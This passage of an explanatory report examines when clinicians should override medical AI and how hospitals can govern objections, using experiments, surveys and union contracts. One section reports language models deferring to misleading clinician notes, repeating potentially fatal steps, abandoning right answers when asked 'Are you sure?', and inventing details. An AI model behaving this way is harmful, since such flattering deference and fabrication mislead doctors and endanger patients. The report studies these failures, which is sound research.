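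The calculation assumes that every output is either right or wrong, and that a clinician who rejects a wrong output then makes the right decision. This is reasonable for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, but less so for the AI Clinician's 25 treatments, because a doctor can reject a bad treatment and choose another bad one. If clinicians found the right alternative only 60% of the time, they would correct 60 errors instead of 100 when using the tool that is right in 800 cases, and their overrides would do more harm than good.

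It also assumes that clinicians don't change their behaviour as the tool improves. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a tool rarely makes mistakes. They may also reject fewer correct outputs. If they rejected 20% of the 95% accurate tool's wrong outputs and 2% of its correct ones, 941 of 1,000 decisions would be correct, which is well above 880 but slightly below the 950 from always following the tool.

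The assumption that matters most is that all mistakes are equally harmful. Applied to the sepsis alert in the Boston study, where about one flag in seven was right, the rule would favour a nurse who dismissed every alert. That is absurd, because a missed case of sepsis is far worse than an unnecessary blood test. To allow for the difference, let *W* be the harm from following a wrong output and *R* the harm from rejecting a right one. Overrides reduce harm when

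(1 − *a*)*dW* > *afR*.

Suppose the 95% accurate tool recommends a risky drug for a condition that isn't urgent. Following a wrong output does ten units of harm, and rejecting a right one does one unit by delaying treatment. Always following the tool causes 500 units of harm per 1,000 outputs. With overrides, the total falls to 345, even though nearly four in five overrides are mistaken. For this tool, overrides reduce total harm whenever the harm of following a wrong output (*W*) is more than 3.8 times the harm of rejecting a right one (*R*).

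The balance of harms can also favour following the tool. If rejecting a right output is three times as harmful as following a wrong one, always following the 80% accurate tool causes 200 units of harm, while overriding it as in the example causes 340. A hospital therefore has reason to give clinicians more freedom to refuse a dangerous treatment than to skip a harmless test. The distinction is not always clear. Two litres of fluid could have harmed Hart's patient, but delaying fluids can also be dangerous if low blood pressure is due to sepsis.

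### How many wrong outputs do clinicians catch?

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, ran an experiment that resembles the invented example. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but its actual accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and 0% for the last ten.

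The AI was 90% accurate, but the participants' final answers were right only 81% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. These figures put *f*, the share of right outputs they rejected, between about 10% (if they accepted every wrong output) and about 21% (if they caught every wrong output).

When the AI was right 60% or 50% of the time, the participants did better than the AI but worse than people in the study did before seeing its answers. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, but the participants rejected only 58% of those outputs. The researchers also paired those recordings with pictures of different heart sounds, which could have alerted the participants or confused them.

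Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly whether anything had changed. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although their unaided accuracy had not fallen. Clinicians on a ward could also examine the patient, and a tool would rarely fail so completely. But they would have less time, and a slower decline in the AI's reliability would be harder to notice.

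Experience helps radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions but doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than with products in use, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in practice.

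People also defer to bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Doctors may therefore find a colleague's wrong advice no easier to resist than an AI's, which matters when a hospital sends disagreements to a second doctor.

Override rates don't show how clinicians handle cases the AI misses, because there is no alert to override. Ten readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast screening cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that clinicians may overlook more cases when the AI misses them too. With a sepsis alert that misses 13 of 33 cases, nurses have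 nothing to reject in those 13 and may be reassured by the lack of an alert.

### Explanations, first opinions and training

There is only weak evidence that explanations reduce automation bias, although they are the usual remedy. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce the bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Sánchez points out that two methods of explaining a model can give contradictory accounts of the same prediction. A clinician may find either account convincing without being any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

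Clinicians can be asked to decide before they see the AI's answer, so that it can't influence their first opinion. This did not improve overall accuracy when Schlicker and colleagues tested it with heart sounds. Half the participants classified each sound before seeing the output and could then change their answer. When every output was wrong, this group did worse, with 52% of final answers right compared with 65% in the other group.

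Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. This puts hospitals in an awkward position, because the procedure may not protect patients from the AI's errors even if it protects doctors in court. It could still have other benefits, such as giving doctors practice at reading scans without AI.

Training has not solved the problem either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Those whose advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the errors' effect.

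The clinicians who stand to gain the most from AI may also be the least able to reject its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement. Hospitals therefore can't rely on the junior staff who benefit from AI to catch its errors.

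### When the AI agrees too easily

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may change its answer when a doctor argues with it, whereas a sepsis score doesn't change with a nurse's opinion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a doctor's reasoning affects a model's answers. They used 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 versions of eight models, since replaced by newer ones. Each model was first given only the case and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. It was then given the case with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis.

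When an expert's notes included the correct diagnosis, the models' lists contained it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. All 21 versions improved, although part of the gain probably came from copying the notes. When the notes omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often. The drop ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost none for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

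The misleading notes also recommended next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, some of them dangerous. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues reduced this by asking each model the same question 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. This cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32% to 5%. Telling a model that the clinician was unsure also made it less likely to follow bad notes, without losing the benefit of good ones.

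The study tested language models' responses to notes and did not examine how doctors respond to the models. Still, it suggests that a doctor who persuades a model to agree with her has learned little about whether she is right. If she wants a second opinion, she should get the model's answer before giving it her own.

Even a neutral challenge can make an AI's answers worse. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of ten language models in which asking "Are you sure?" with no new information lowered diagnostic accuracy, because the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A specific objection can work better. In a trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a medical model called AMIE corrected itself when cardiologists asked about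 details it had invented.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A clinician can reject a wrong output only if she can still do the task herself. The most direct evidence that she may lose this ability comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed in the three months before their centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in the colonoscopies they still performed without AI.

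The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the fall. The study also doesn't show whether any loss of skill lasts. Any loss has to be weighed against the benefit of using the AI. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the loss of skill is real, it matters most when the AI is unavailable or misses something. In the earlier calculation, *d* could fall over the years even if the tool doesn't change, and a hospital that measured *d* only once would not notice.

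### Do patients do better?

Very little research examines what happens to patients after overrides. Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, only five looked at harm from medication, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of it. That is a good reason to worry about inappropriate overrides, but the studies don't show how much harm appropriate overrides prevented, so we can't tell from them whether patients would be safer if doctors overrode fewer alerts.

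The evidence about clinicians and AI working together is better. The largest trial that Sánchez reviews randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which may be ones that screening missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or show how much the radiologists' disagreements with the AI contributed to these results.

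Results for complicated diagnoses are less encouraging. In a randomised trial of 50 physicians working on written cases, those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to use much of its good advice, though the trial did not establish why. GPT-4 is now an old model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in physicians' performance on patient care tasks.

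Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how easily doctors can check the output. A radiologist can look again at a spot the AI has marked on a mammogram, but checking a fluent argument for a rare diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. This explanation fits the evidence, but as Sánchez acknowledges, nobody has tested it directly.

The cardiology trial supports human review. Cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, though they described many of these hallucinations as mild. Cardiologists who supervised the model usually spotted them, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. They could compare the responses with the patients' test results, which may be why they did better than the participants who had to judge heart sounds alone.

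### Is a "clinician in the loop" a safeguard?

Regulators in the United States and Europe rely heavily on human oversight to make medical AI safe. In *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who lack the time and information for it. They describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the tool's output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

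In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warned against depending on clinicians' watchfulness. In *Who's really in the loop?*, published in the Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to superficial approval.

The experiments largely support these critics. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't easily tell when a tool has got worse, and most participants in the heart sound study didn't notice. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers should share the responsibility, because they can monitor results across many patients. But clinicians' overrides can still be useful. When the AI in the heart sound study was right only half the time, participants who could reject its answers did better than the AI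 alone. The endocrinologist is also in a good position to disagree with the tool, because she has just looked at the nodule herself.

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen see the same weaknesses but would keep clinicians in the loop. In a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they argue that to be effective, clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. A right to override would by itself give clinicians only the authority.

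According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price, author of *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians limited, clearly defined oversight roles for now, with training and support. In the longer term, he would rely on clinicians less and have regulators and hospitals evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work without constant supervision. This would help most in places with few doctors, where careful review is least realistic.

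*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) argues more directly for reducing human involvement, on the grounds that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. It acknowledges that these tasks don't cover all of clinical practice. The override calculation shows how AI alone can do better, because a doctor who rejects even a small share of a very accurate tool's outputs may introduce more errors than she corrects. But the calculation depends on the tool's accuracy with her own patients, which a high score on written cases doesn't establish, particularly if someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to write down.

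The physicians Parsons and Rodman would divide the work differently. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but think doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions, which involve weighing a patient's circumstances and accepting risk. On this view, Hart could still object to the fluids, but Beebe should defer to a sepsis tool that had proved more accurate than nurses at recognising sepsis. Today's sepsis alerts are far from meeting that standard.

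## How can a hospital hear objections without weakening oversight?

Clinicians catch some AI errors that a hospital's own checks miss, but they also reject good AI advice, so a hospital can't change a tool every time someone objects to it. It has to let a nurse act quickly for her own patient, but require more evidence before changing anything for other patients. This is easier if the hospital first works out what she is objecting to.

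### Four things a clinician may challenge

An objection to a sepsis alert may concern one output, the threshold or protocol, the tool's continued use, or the purpose it serves. The more patients a change would affect, the more evidence and the more people the decision needs. A hospital could divide the decisions like this:

| What she challenges | Example | Who should decide | How fast | What stays fixed meanwhile |
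|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One output** | "His heart is racing because he has just had physiotherapy." | The clinician treating him, or a physician if the treatment needs a physician's order | Minutes | The tool's settings for everyone else |
| **The threshold or protocol** | "Dialysis patients shouldn't get the standard fluid order." | The doctor in charge of sepsis care, with a bedside nurse, a relevant specialist and an analyst | A day for a temporary fix, a month for a permanent one | The model, and the rules for patients the objection doesn't concern |
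| **Continued use** | "The alert has missed more cases since the last update." | A safety officer for a temporary suspension, the AI committee for a permanent one | Hours for the first, a month for the second | The records needed to investigate, and some other way of screening for sepsis |
| **Purpose** | "Managers want to use the sepsis scores to decide how many nurses each ward gets." | Senior executives, after hearing from staff and patients | Before the new use begins | Legal limits on the use of patients' data |

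The time limits are suggestions and don't come from any law or standard.

A clinician can be right to reject one of a tool's outputs even when the hospital should keep using the tool. Beebe was right about her patient, but that was no reason to retire the alert. A hospital therefore shouldn't make a nurse prove that a tool is bad before she can set aside one output.

Security controls should stay fixed at all four levels. A nurse who doubts an alert may not borrow a colleague's password to read other patients' records, and a ward may not switch off the access log because staff dislike being watched. Staff can ask the hospital to change a control, but they have to comply with it in the meantime, because a breach could expose thousands of patients who have nothing to do with the dispute.

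### Calling a second clinician

The quickest way to settle a dispute about one AI output is to call a clinician who can change the order. UC Davis tells its nurses to do this, and in Henderson it happened by luck. That clinician can examine the patient and choose another treatment, but has no power over the tool.

Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people about AI in American and British radiology, most of them radiologists or radiation oncologists. One British radiologist had heard of a case in which an AI tool reported bleeding in a patient's brain and a radiologist found none. The treating physician saw the AI's result and insisted that the radiologist phone a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night to confirm there was no bleed.

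The story is second-hand, but it shows that escalation can be used to challenge a human's opinion as well as an AI's. Calling the specialist was defensible, because treating a bleed that isn't there can be as dangerous as missing one. But the call took up two specialists' time, and a hospital whose tool raises many false alarms would not have time to call about each one. Escalation is appropriate when either choice could seriously harm the patient and there is time for a phone call.

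Calling a second clinician fails when nobody answers, so the hospital needs to name another person to call. It also fails when rank gets in the way, so a nurse in Hart's position should be able to call the physician directly after the charge nurse has overruled her. Even when the call goes through, the second clinician may also be wrong.

### Reporting a problem

A phone call about one patient helps only that patient unless somebody also reports the problem to the people who run the tool. Hospital staff already file incident reports about falls and medication errors, and *Clinically Aligned AI Governance* (Divakaran, 2026) recommends reporting AI problems through the same system. Staff know how to use it, and the people who read the reports have experience investigating harm. The Joint Commission's voluntary guidance also encourages confidential reporting.

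Divakaran supports the proposal with an analysis of more than 1,100 AI incidents, most of which came to light after the systems were in use. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a tool can rarely injure anyone before then. The better argument is that a written report leaves the hospital with a dated record of the warning.

Incident reports can capture a visible event, such as a dialysis patient needing oxygen after receiving too much fluid, but they often miss alerts that never appeared. They can also overwhelm the people who read them. At the Boston rates, if nurses at a hospital with 1,000 stays a month reported every false sepsis alarm, the safety office would get about 120 reports a month about a tool that was working normally. The office would do better to ask for reports of harm, near misses and suspected patterns, such as repeated false alarms in patients with leukaemia.

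Staff will also stop reporting if nobody replies. Parker, Economou and Silcox's 2024 study of American health systems, *AI Governance in Health Systems*, found that many were still developing ways for users to raise concerns about an AI tool or report that it seemed to have got worse.

### Who can switch a tool off?

Some reports are too serious to wait for a committee's next meeting. In *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose that hospitals specify in advance, for every important AI tool, at least one condition under which a named person outside the team running it can demand a formal review. That person might work in the clinical safety office or sit on the ethics committee. The hospital would also specify what evidence the person needs and what they may do. For tools with serious consequences that patients can't realistically avoid, Liu and Liu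 would let representatives of the people affected require the hospital to reconsider or pause the tool. The representatives would hold this power collectively, so no individual could veto a service that others use.

The hospital also needs the supplier's cooperation. Liu and Liu want contracts to let hospitals pause or disable a tool and, where possible, return to an earlier version. Otherwise, a safety officer with the authority to suspend a sepsis alert might have no technical way to do so without disrupting the rest of the record software.

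If no one is officially allowed to turn off an AI tool, staff may do it anyway. A British radiologist told Ganesh et al. that colleagues who had not been consulted about a stroke detection tool were biased against it, and that some turned it off. When a shutdown is unofficial, no one records the reason or arranges a substitute, and the tool may be on for one shift and off for the next. A doctor could then rely on it to check a scan when it is off.

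It matters who decides whether to adopt or retire a tool. In the health systems that Parker and colleagues studied, this was sometimes the person whose budget paid for it, sometimes a review group, and sometimes senior executives. Someone who chose and paid for a tool has an obvious reason to delay retiring it. A safety officer has the opposite bias, because people will blame her for leaving a dangerous tool on but rarely for turning off a useful one.

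Suspending an AI tool can put patients at risk. If the hospital with 1,000 stays a month turns its sepsis alert off for a month, about 20 patients who have or will develop sepsis will go unflagged. Staff would have recognised some of them without the alert, but probably not all. Every suspension should therefore have an end date and a replacement, such as having nurses screen patients by hand. The hospital can often suspend part of a system rather than all of it. In a case like Hart's, it could withdraw the automatic fluid order and keep the alert.

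### What can a central committee do?

Many hospitals send larger questions, such as whether to buy or keep a tool, to a central AI committee. Its members usually come from clinical care, IT, law, privacy and other departments. Parker and colleagues convened people from six health systems and interviewed others. The committees reviewed tools before use and kept an inventory. Some could veto a tool, while others could only advise. If an advisory committee recommended against a tool that executives badly wanted, it might then look for ways to reduce the risks. Some systems named one person to monitor each tool, and others scheduled audits that could lead to retiring it.

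A committee's veto can work in practice. CommonSpirit Health, which runs about 150 American hospitals, was renegotiating a contract for software that drafts notes from conversations with patients. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) reports that a 25-member committee dropped the supplier when it could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data. But that decision was about data security, and the contract was already being renegotiated. It is harder to withdraw a clinical tool mid-contract on the grounds that nurses on one ward distrust it.

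Other committees are reluctant to refuse a tool. An American radiation oncologist interviewed by Ganesh and colleagues said the committee there mostly asks for better documentation, partly because people might find ways around a committee that said no too forcefully. Committees elsewhere act as gatekeepers and require a tool to pass several thresholds. Both kinds of committee do most of their work before the tool is in use. A British radiation oncologist said that getting a tool approved takes so much effort that monitoring it is "an afterthought", whereas a human doing the same job would face audits and appraisals.

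A clinician's objection usually comes after approval, when the committee is paying the least attention. Committees may also depend on unpaid work. Ganesh and colleagues found that many of the people who set up AI oversight in their departments were volunteers, sometimes medical students or junior doctors who would soon move on.

### Having a committee and knowing what is running

The best American figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the federal health department. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their record software. Of those, 66% had a committee or task force that evaluated it, and 79% monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, but only 58% monitored all or most of them.

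The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's technology, usually the chief information officer, but 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital monitored its models. About half of the hospitals replied. Hospitals with poor oversight may have been less willing to reply, so oversight could be worse across all hospitals than among those that did.

Two smaller surveys suggest the same gap, but both need caution. Censinet's *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025) found that, of 51 healthcare organisations, 84% had an AI committee and 59% formally required approval before anyone could use a tool, so at least 13 of the 43 with a committee had no such requirement. About half relied on informal discovery to learn which of their products contained AI, and five used automated monitoring. Censinet sells software for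 managing these risks, so it gains if hospitals think they need it, and 51 organisations are too few for precise percentages.

HFMA's *Health system adoption of AI outpaces internal governance and strategy* (2025), from an association of hospital finance managers and a market research company, reports that 88% of health systems used AI but only 18% had both a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy. The 18% figure makes oversight look rarer than it is because it counts only systems that had both. Nearly 70% of finance chiefs said they had some governance structure.

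A hospital with a committee can still lose track of its AI tools. An American radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues that the department had acquired AI piece by piece, then realised that it had five tools and wasn't really tracking the quality of any. People interviewed by Parker and colleagues said that tools are missed, particularly when a supplier adds AI to software the hospital already owns. In 2022, California's attorney general asked hospital chief executives for a list of the commercial decision tools they used, and Parker and colleagues write that the request made clear the need for a central inventory.

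An inventory matters to clinicians because a nurse can't get an answer about a tool that nobody is responsible for. It also matters for clinicians' trust in later tools. Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, held focus groups with 19 clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. Participants described weak oversight of how hospitals validate and audit AI. They cited Epic's sepsis model as a poorly validated tool whose false alarms could make clinicians distrust future tools. The groups were small, and most of the people invited did not take part, but the worry is reasonable, because staff have less reason to trust a hospital about a new alert if it ignored well-founded complaints about an earlier one.

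### The three-layer model

Divakaran argues that committees set up specially for AI often have little influence on patient safety, because they work alongside the hospital's existing safety system instead of within it. The alternative is a three-layer model based on the "three lines" that banks and other organisations use to manage risk. For a sepsis alert, it would work like this:

- **Purpose.** Executives and senior clinicians decide why the hospital wants the alert, which patients it is for and what nobody may use it for.
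- **Risk and control.** Clinical teams own the day-to-day risks. Specialists in safety, data and IT check the alert's accuracy, control updates and investigate incidents.
- **Assurance.** Internal auditors and outside regulators check that the other two layers are doing their work.

Problems and decisions are supposed to pass between the layers in both directions. The main attraction for a clinician is the separation of duties. The people who wanted the alert don't decide whether it is safe, and someone else checks the work of those who do.

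Chang and colleagues note that hospitals already have something like this, since 74% of those using predictive AI said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating it. But when several bodies are accountable, each may expect another to do the work. Ganesh and colleagues interviewed people who agreed that somebody should monitor AI tools but could not say whether it should be the department, a central hospital group or the National Health Service.

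Divakaran offers little evidence that the model works better than a committee. The paper is conceptual, and one of its examples of good practice is a committee, the AI steering group at the University of Wisconsin's health system. The two designs are compatible if the committee reports to the people who already handle patient safety. The model's greater weakness is that it does not require anyone to decide on clinicians' objections. A nurse can file a report in the second layer, but an auditor could approve a hospital that collected her reports properly and did nothing about them.

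### Giving staff a share of the decision

Joint committees and union contracts give staff some power. The federal bill would require a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers. The largest existing arrangement comes from a labour agreement that Kaiser Permanente negotiated in 2025 with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 nurses, technicians and other workers. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* calls it the first comprehensive agreement by a major American healthcare employer to include workers at every stage of decisions about AI, from identifying problems to designing tools and training staff.

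At Kaiser Permanente, a small group of senior people sets the AI strategy for the whole organisation, while thousands of unit teams suggest problems that AI might solve. Its agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, *AI and Technology* (2025), also commits both sides to telling workers promptly about new technology that affects their jobs. The ability to suggest uses for AI is valuable, but it is different from the power to stop a tool that has gone wrong.

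It is too early to know whether the agreement helps patients. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) document how the two sides reached it in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. In April 2026, Kaiser executives Holmes and Peasnall (2026) told employees in *Alliance union agreements ratified* that workers had ratified the 52 contracts negotiated in that round. In July, *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs and patient care worse* (Johnson, 2026) reported complaints from Kaiser nurses who answer advice and triage calls. The Alliance doesn't represent all of Kaiser's nurses, so these complaints aren't a fair test of the agreement, but they show that a partnership at the top of an organisation can fail to reach everyone who works there.

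Other contracts give nurses a range of powers:

- **A say.** Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* reports that nurses at 17 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare, a large American chain, ratified contracts in 2024 that their union said would give them a say in how the hospitals introduce AI.
- **Review before use.** According to Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026), nurses at one New York hospital won the right in 2025 to review AI tools before deployment.
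- **Approval.** At Mission Hospital in North Carolina, the 2024 contract bars the use of AI without the union's approval, the union told Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. The hospital did not comment.
- **Protection of judgment.** NYSNA, the New York State Nurses Association, says that its contract at Brooklyn Methodist Hospital includes provisions to protect nurses' clinical judgment from AI.

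Such clauses are spreading. After strikes in New York in early 2026, nurses won AI safeguards at Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospitals (AJMC, 2026) and, for the first time, at NewYork-Presbyterian (Fortune, 2026). Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won their first later that year (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*, 2026). Nurses at Munson Hospital in Michigan negotiated guardrails before the hospital had bought any diagnostic AI. That is a good time to negotiate, because neither side has money or pride invested in a particular product.

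Contracts have an advantage over most committees because a union can take a breach to arbitration. The Montefiore clause may be an early test. Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) reports the union's allegation that the hospital broke its AI protections by replacing a dozen nurses through a contract with Datavant, a company that uses AI heavily. The dispute is about jobs, not anyone's right to reject an alert.

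Arbitration, however, is too slow to help a patient who is about to receive two litres of fluid. A union with a veto also can't block a tool it doesn't know about, so, like a committee, it could miss AI that arrives in a routine software update. And because a union has to protect its members' jobs as well as their patients, it might block a tool that would help patients but reduce staffing. Requiring the union to give clinical reasons for a refusal, which an independent clinician could review, would limit this risk without reducing the veto to a right to be consulted.

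### Who may choose the threshold?

All these designs leave open who is entitled to make the choices built into a tool. Suppose a hospital can set its sepsis alert at either of two thresholds. Per 1,000 stays, the lower one catches 20 of the 33 sepsis cases and raises 120 false alarms, as in Boston. The higher one, whose figures are invented for comparison, catches 15 cases and raises 60 false alarms. The lower threshold catches five more cases but raises 60 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a case is more than 12 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

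No accuracy study can supply that number. It depends on what happens after an alarm, since a five-minute examination does far less harm than a large volume of fluid can do to a dialysis patient. It also depends on how much weight the hospital gives to patients who wait while the nurse answers false alarms.

Liu and Liu call this kind of choice an "unclaimed decision" because nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying it to the people it affects. The supplier recommends a threshold, a regulator may have reviewed the software, the hospital's committee approves the purchase, and the nurses respond to the alerts. Each can truthfully say that someone else decided how many false alarms are acceptable for each case caught. Liu and Liu argue that approval by all of these bodies permits the hospital to use the tool but does not entitle it to make this choice for patients and staff without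 hearing them. They want hospitals to publish each important tool's purpose and the trade-offs they have accepted, and to hear from the people affected before setting the conditions of use.

Specialists are needed to work out how many cases each threshold would catch, but choosing a threshold also involves a value judgment. Two equally competent sepsis doctors could agree on all the figures in the example and still choose differently, because one worries more about missed cases and the other about exhausted nurses.

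The argument also limits the authority clinicians can claim. A committee of nurses might in good faith set the threshold too high, because nurses deal with the false alarms while patients bear the risk of missed cases. Patients therefore need a say too. Parker and colleagues found that many health systems wanted to include patients but ran into legal and practical difficulties in showing the full review to people who weren't employees. Some consulted existing patient committees instead.

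A more serious objection is that consultation delays useful tools. If a good alert would get antibiotics to five patients a month sooner, a three-month consultation would leave 15 patients waiting longer. Liu and Liu acknowledge this drawback. They also acknowledge that participants may tire of being consulted, and that large organisations will handle the extra work more easily than small ones. They propose a short review for tools whose effects are minor and easily reversed, and would let a small clinic use its existing patient group and safety lead. They describe their proposals as untested.

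The hospital can avoid most of the delay by consulting staff and patients while the tool runs silently for its local test. They could then discuss figures from their own hospital, and the alert would go live no later than it would have otherwise. Participation may also speed up adoption afterwards. MIT Sloan reports that front-line workers at Kaiser were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew personally reassured them. Skipping consultation can cause delay, as it did when staff turned off the stroke tool.

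Consulting clinicians first is harder to justify when a fix is urgent. If an update has stopped the alert from receiving laboratory results, the hospital should fix the problem that day and explain the repair afterward.

### One objection, from the bedside to the protocol

The designs work best together, because each suits a different level of challenge. Suppose software flags a woman with low blood pressure for possible sepsis, and the protocol calls for the standard volume of fluid, but her nurse sees that she has a dialysis catheter.

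| Time limit | Person responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Bedside nurse | Holds the fluids, carries on with the other steps in the protocol, and calls the physician |
| 10 minutes | Physician on call, or the intensive care doctor if there is no answer | Examines the patient, chooses the treatment and records the reason |
| End of the shift | Bedside nurse | Files a short report that objects to the fluid order, not to the flag |
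| Next day | Patient safety officer | Decides whether the hospital needs a temporary fix |
| 2 weeks | Data analyst | Counts what happened to earlier dialysis patients |
| 30 days | Doctor in charge of sepsis care | Makes a decision with a kidney specialist, a bedside nurse and a patient representative, and gives written reasons |
| 1 week after the decision | Clinical software manager | Changes and tests the order form, updates the inventory and tells the staff |
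| 6 months after the change | Chair of the AI committee | Checks the results |

The physician orders a small amount of fluid and a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure. The next day, the safety officer, who does not work for the sepsis team, stops the software from suggesting the standard fluid volume when a patient is on dialysis. The officer leaves the alert on for these patients because nobody has shown that it is wrong about them.

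The analyst finds that the alert flagged 60 dialysis patients in the past year. Ten dialysis patients had sepsis, and the alert caught six of them. Of the 54 it flagged wrongly, 25 received the full volume of fluid before a physician had examined them, and four of those needed treatment for fluid in the lungs. The nurse receives these totals without patients' names.

The group considers two changes. Raising the threshold for dialysis patients would have cut the false alarms from 54 to 26, but the alert would have caught four of the ten sepsis cases instead of six. Changing the protocol would leave the alarms as they are and require a physician to choose the volume of fluid for anyone on dialysis. The group changes the protocol because the injuries came from the fluids and a higher threshold would have missed two more patients. The figures for the threshold are also very uncertain because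 there were so few cases. The model stays the same, so the hospital doesn't need the supplier or a regulator to agree.

The new rule could itself harm patients with sepsis if they have to wait for a physician. In six months, the hospital can expect about 30 flagged dialysis patients, only three of them with sepsis. Three cases are too few to show whether more patients survive, so the chair of the AI committee checks how long each flagged patient waited for a decision. If the waits are too long at night, the hospital could let an advanced practice nurse choose the volume.

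The group might instead have rejected the objection, for example if the analyst had found that no dialysis patient was harmed and several had improved after the standard volume. The group would then give the nurse its reasons, and she could ask the hospital's patient safety committee to review the decision if she had new evidence. She could still withhold the fluids and call a physician for the next dialysis patient who worried her. The hospital could reasonably discipline her if she withheld them without calling anyone.

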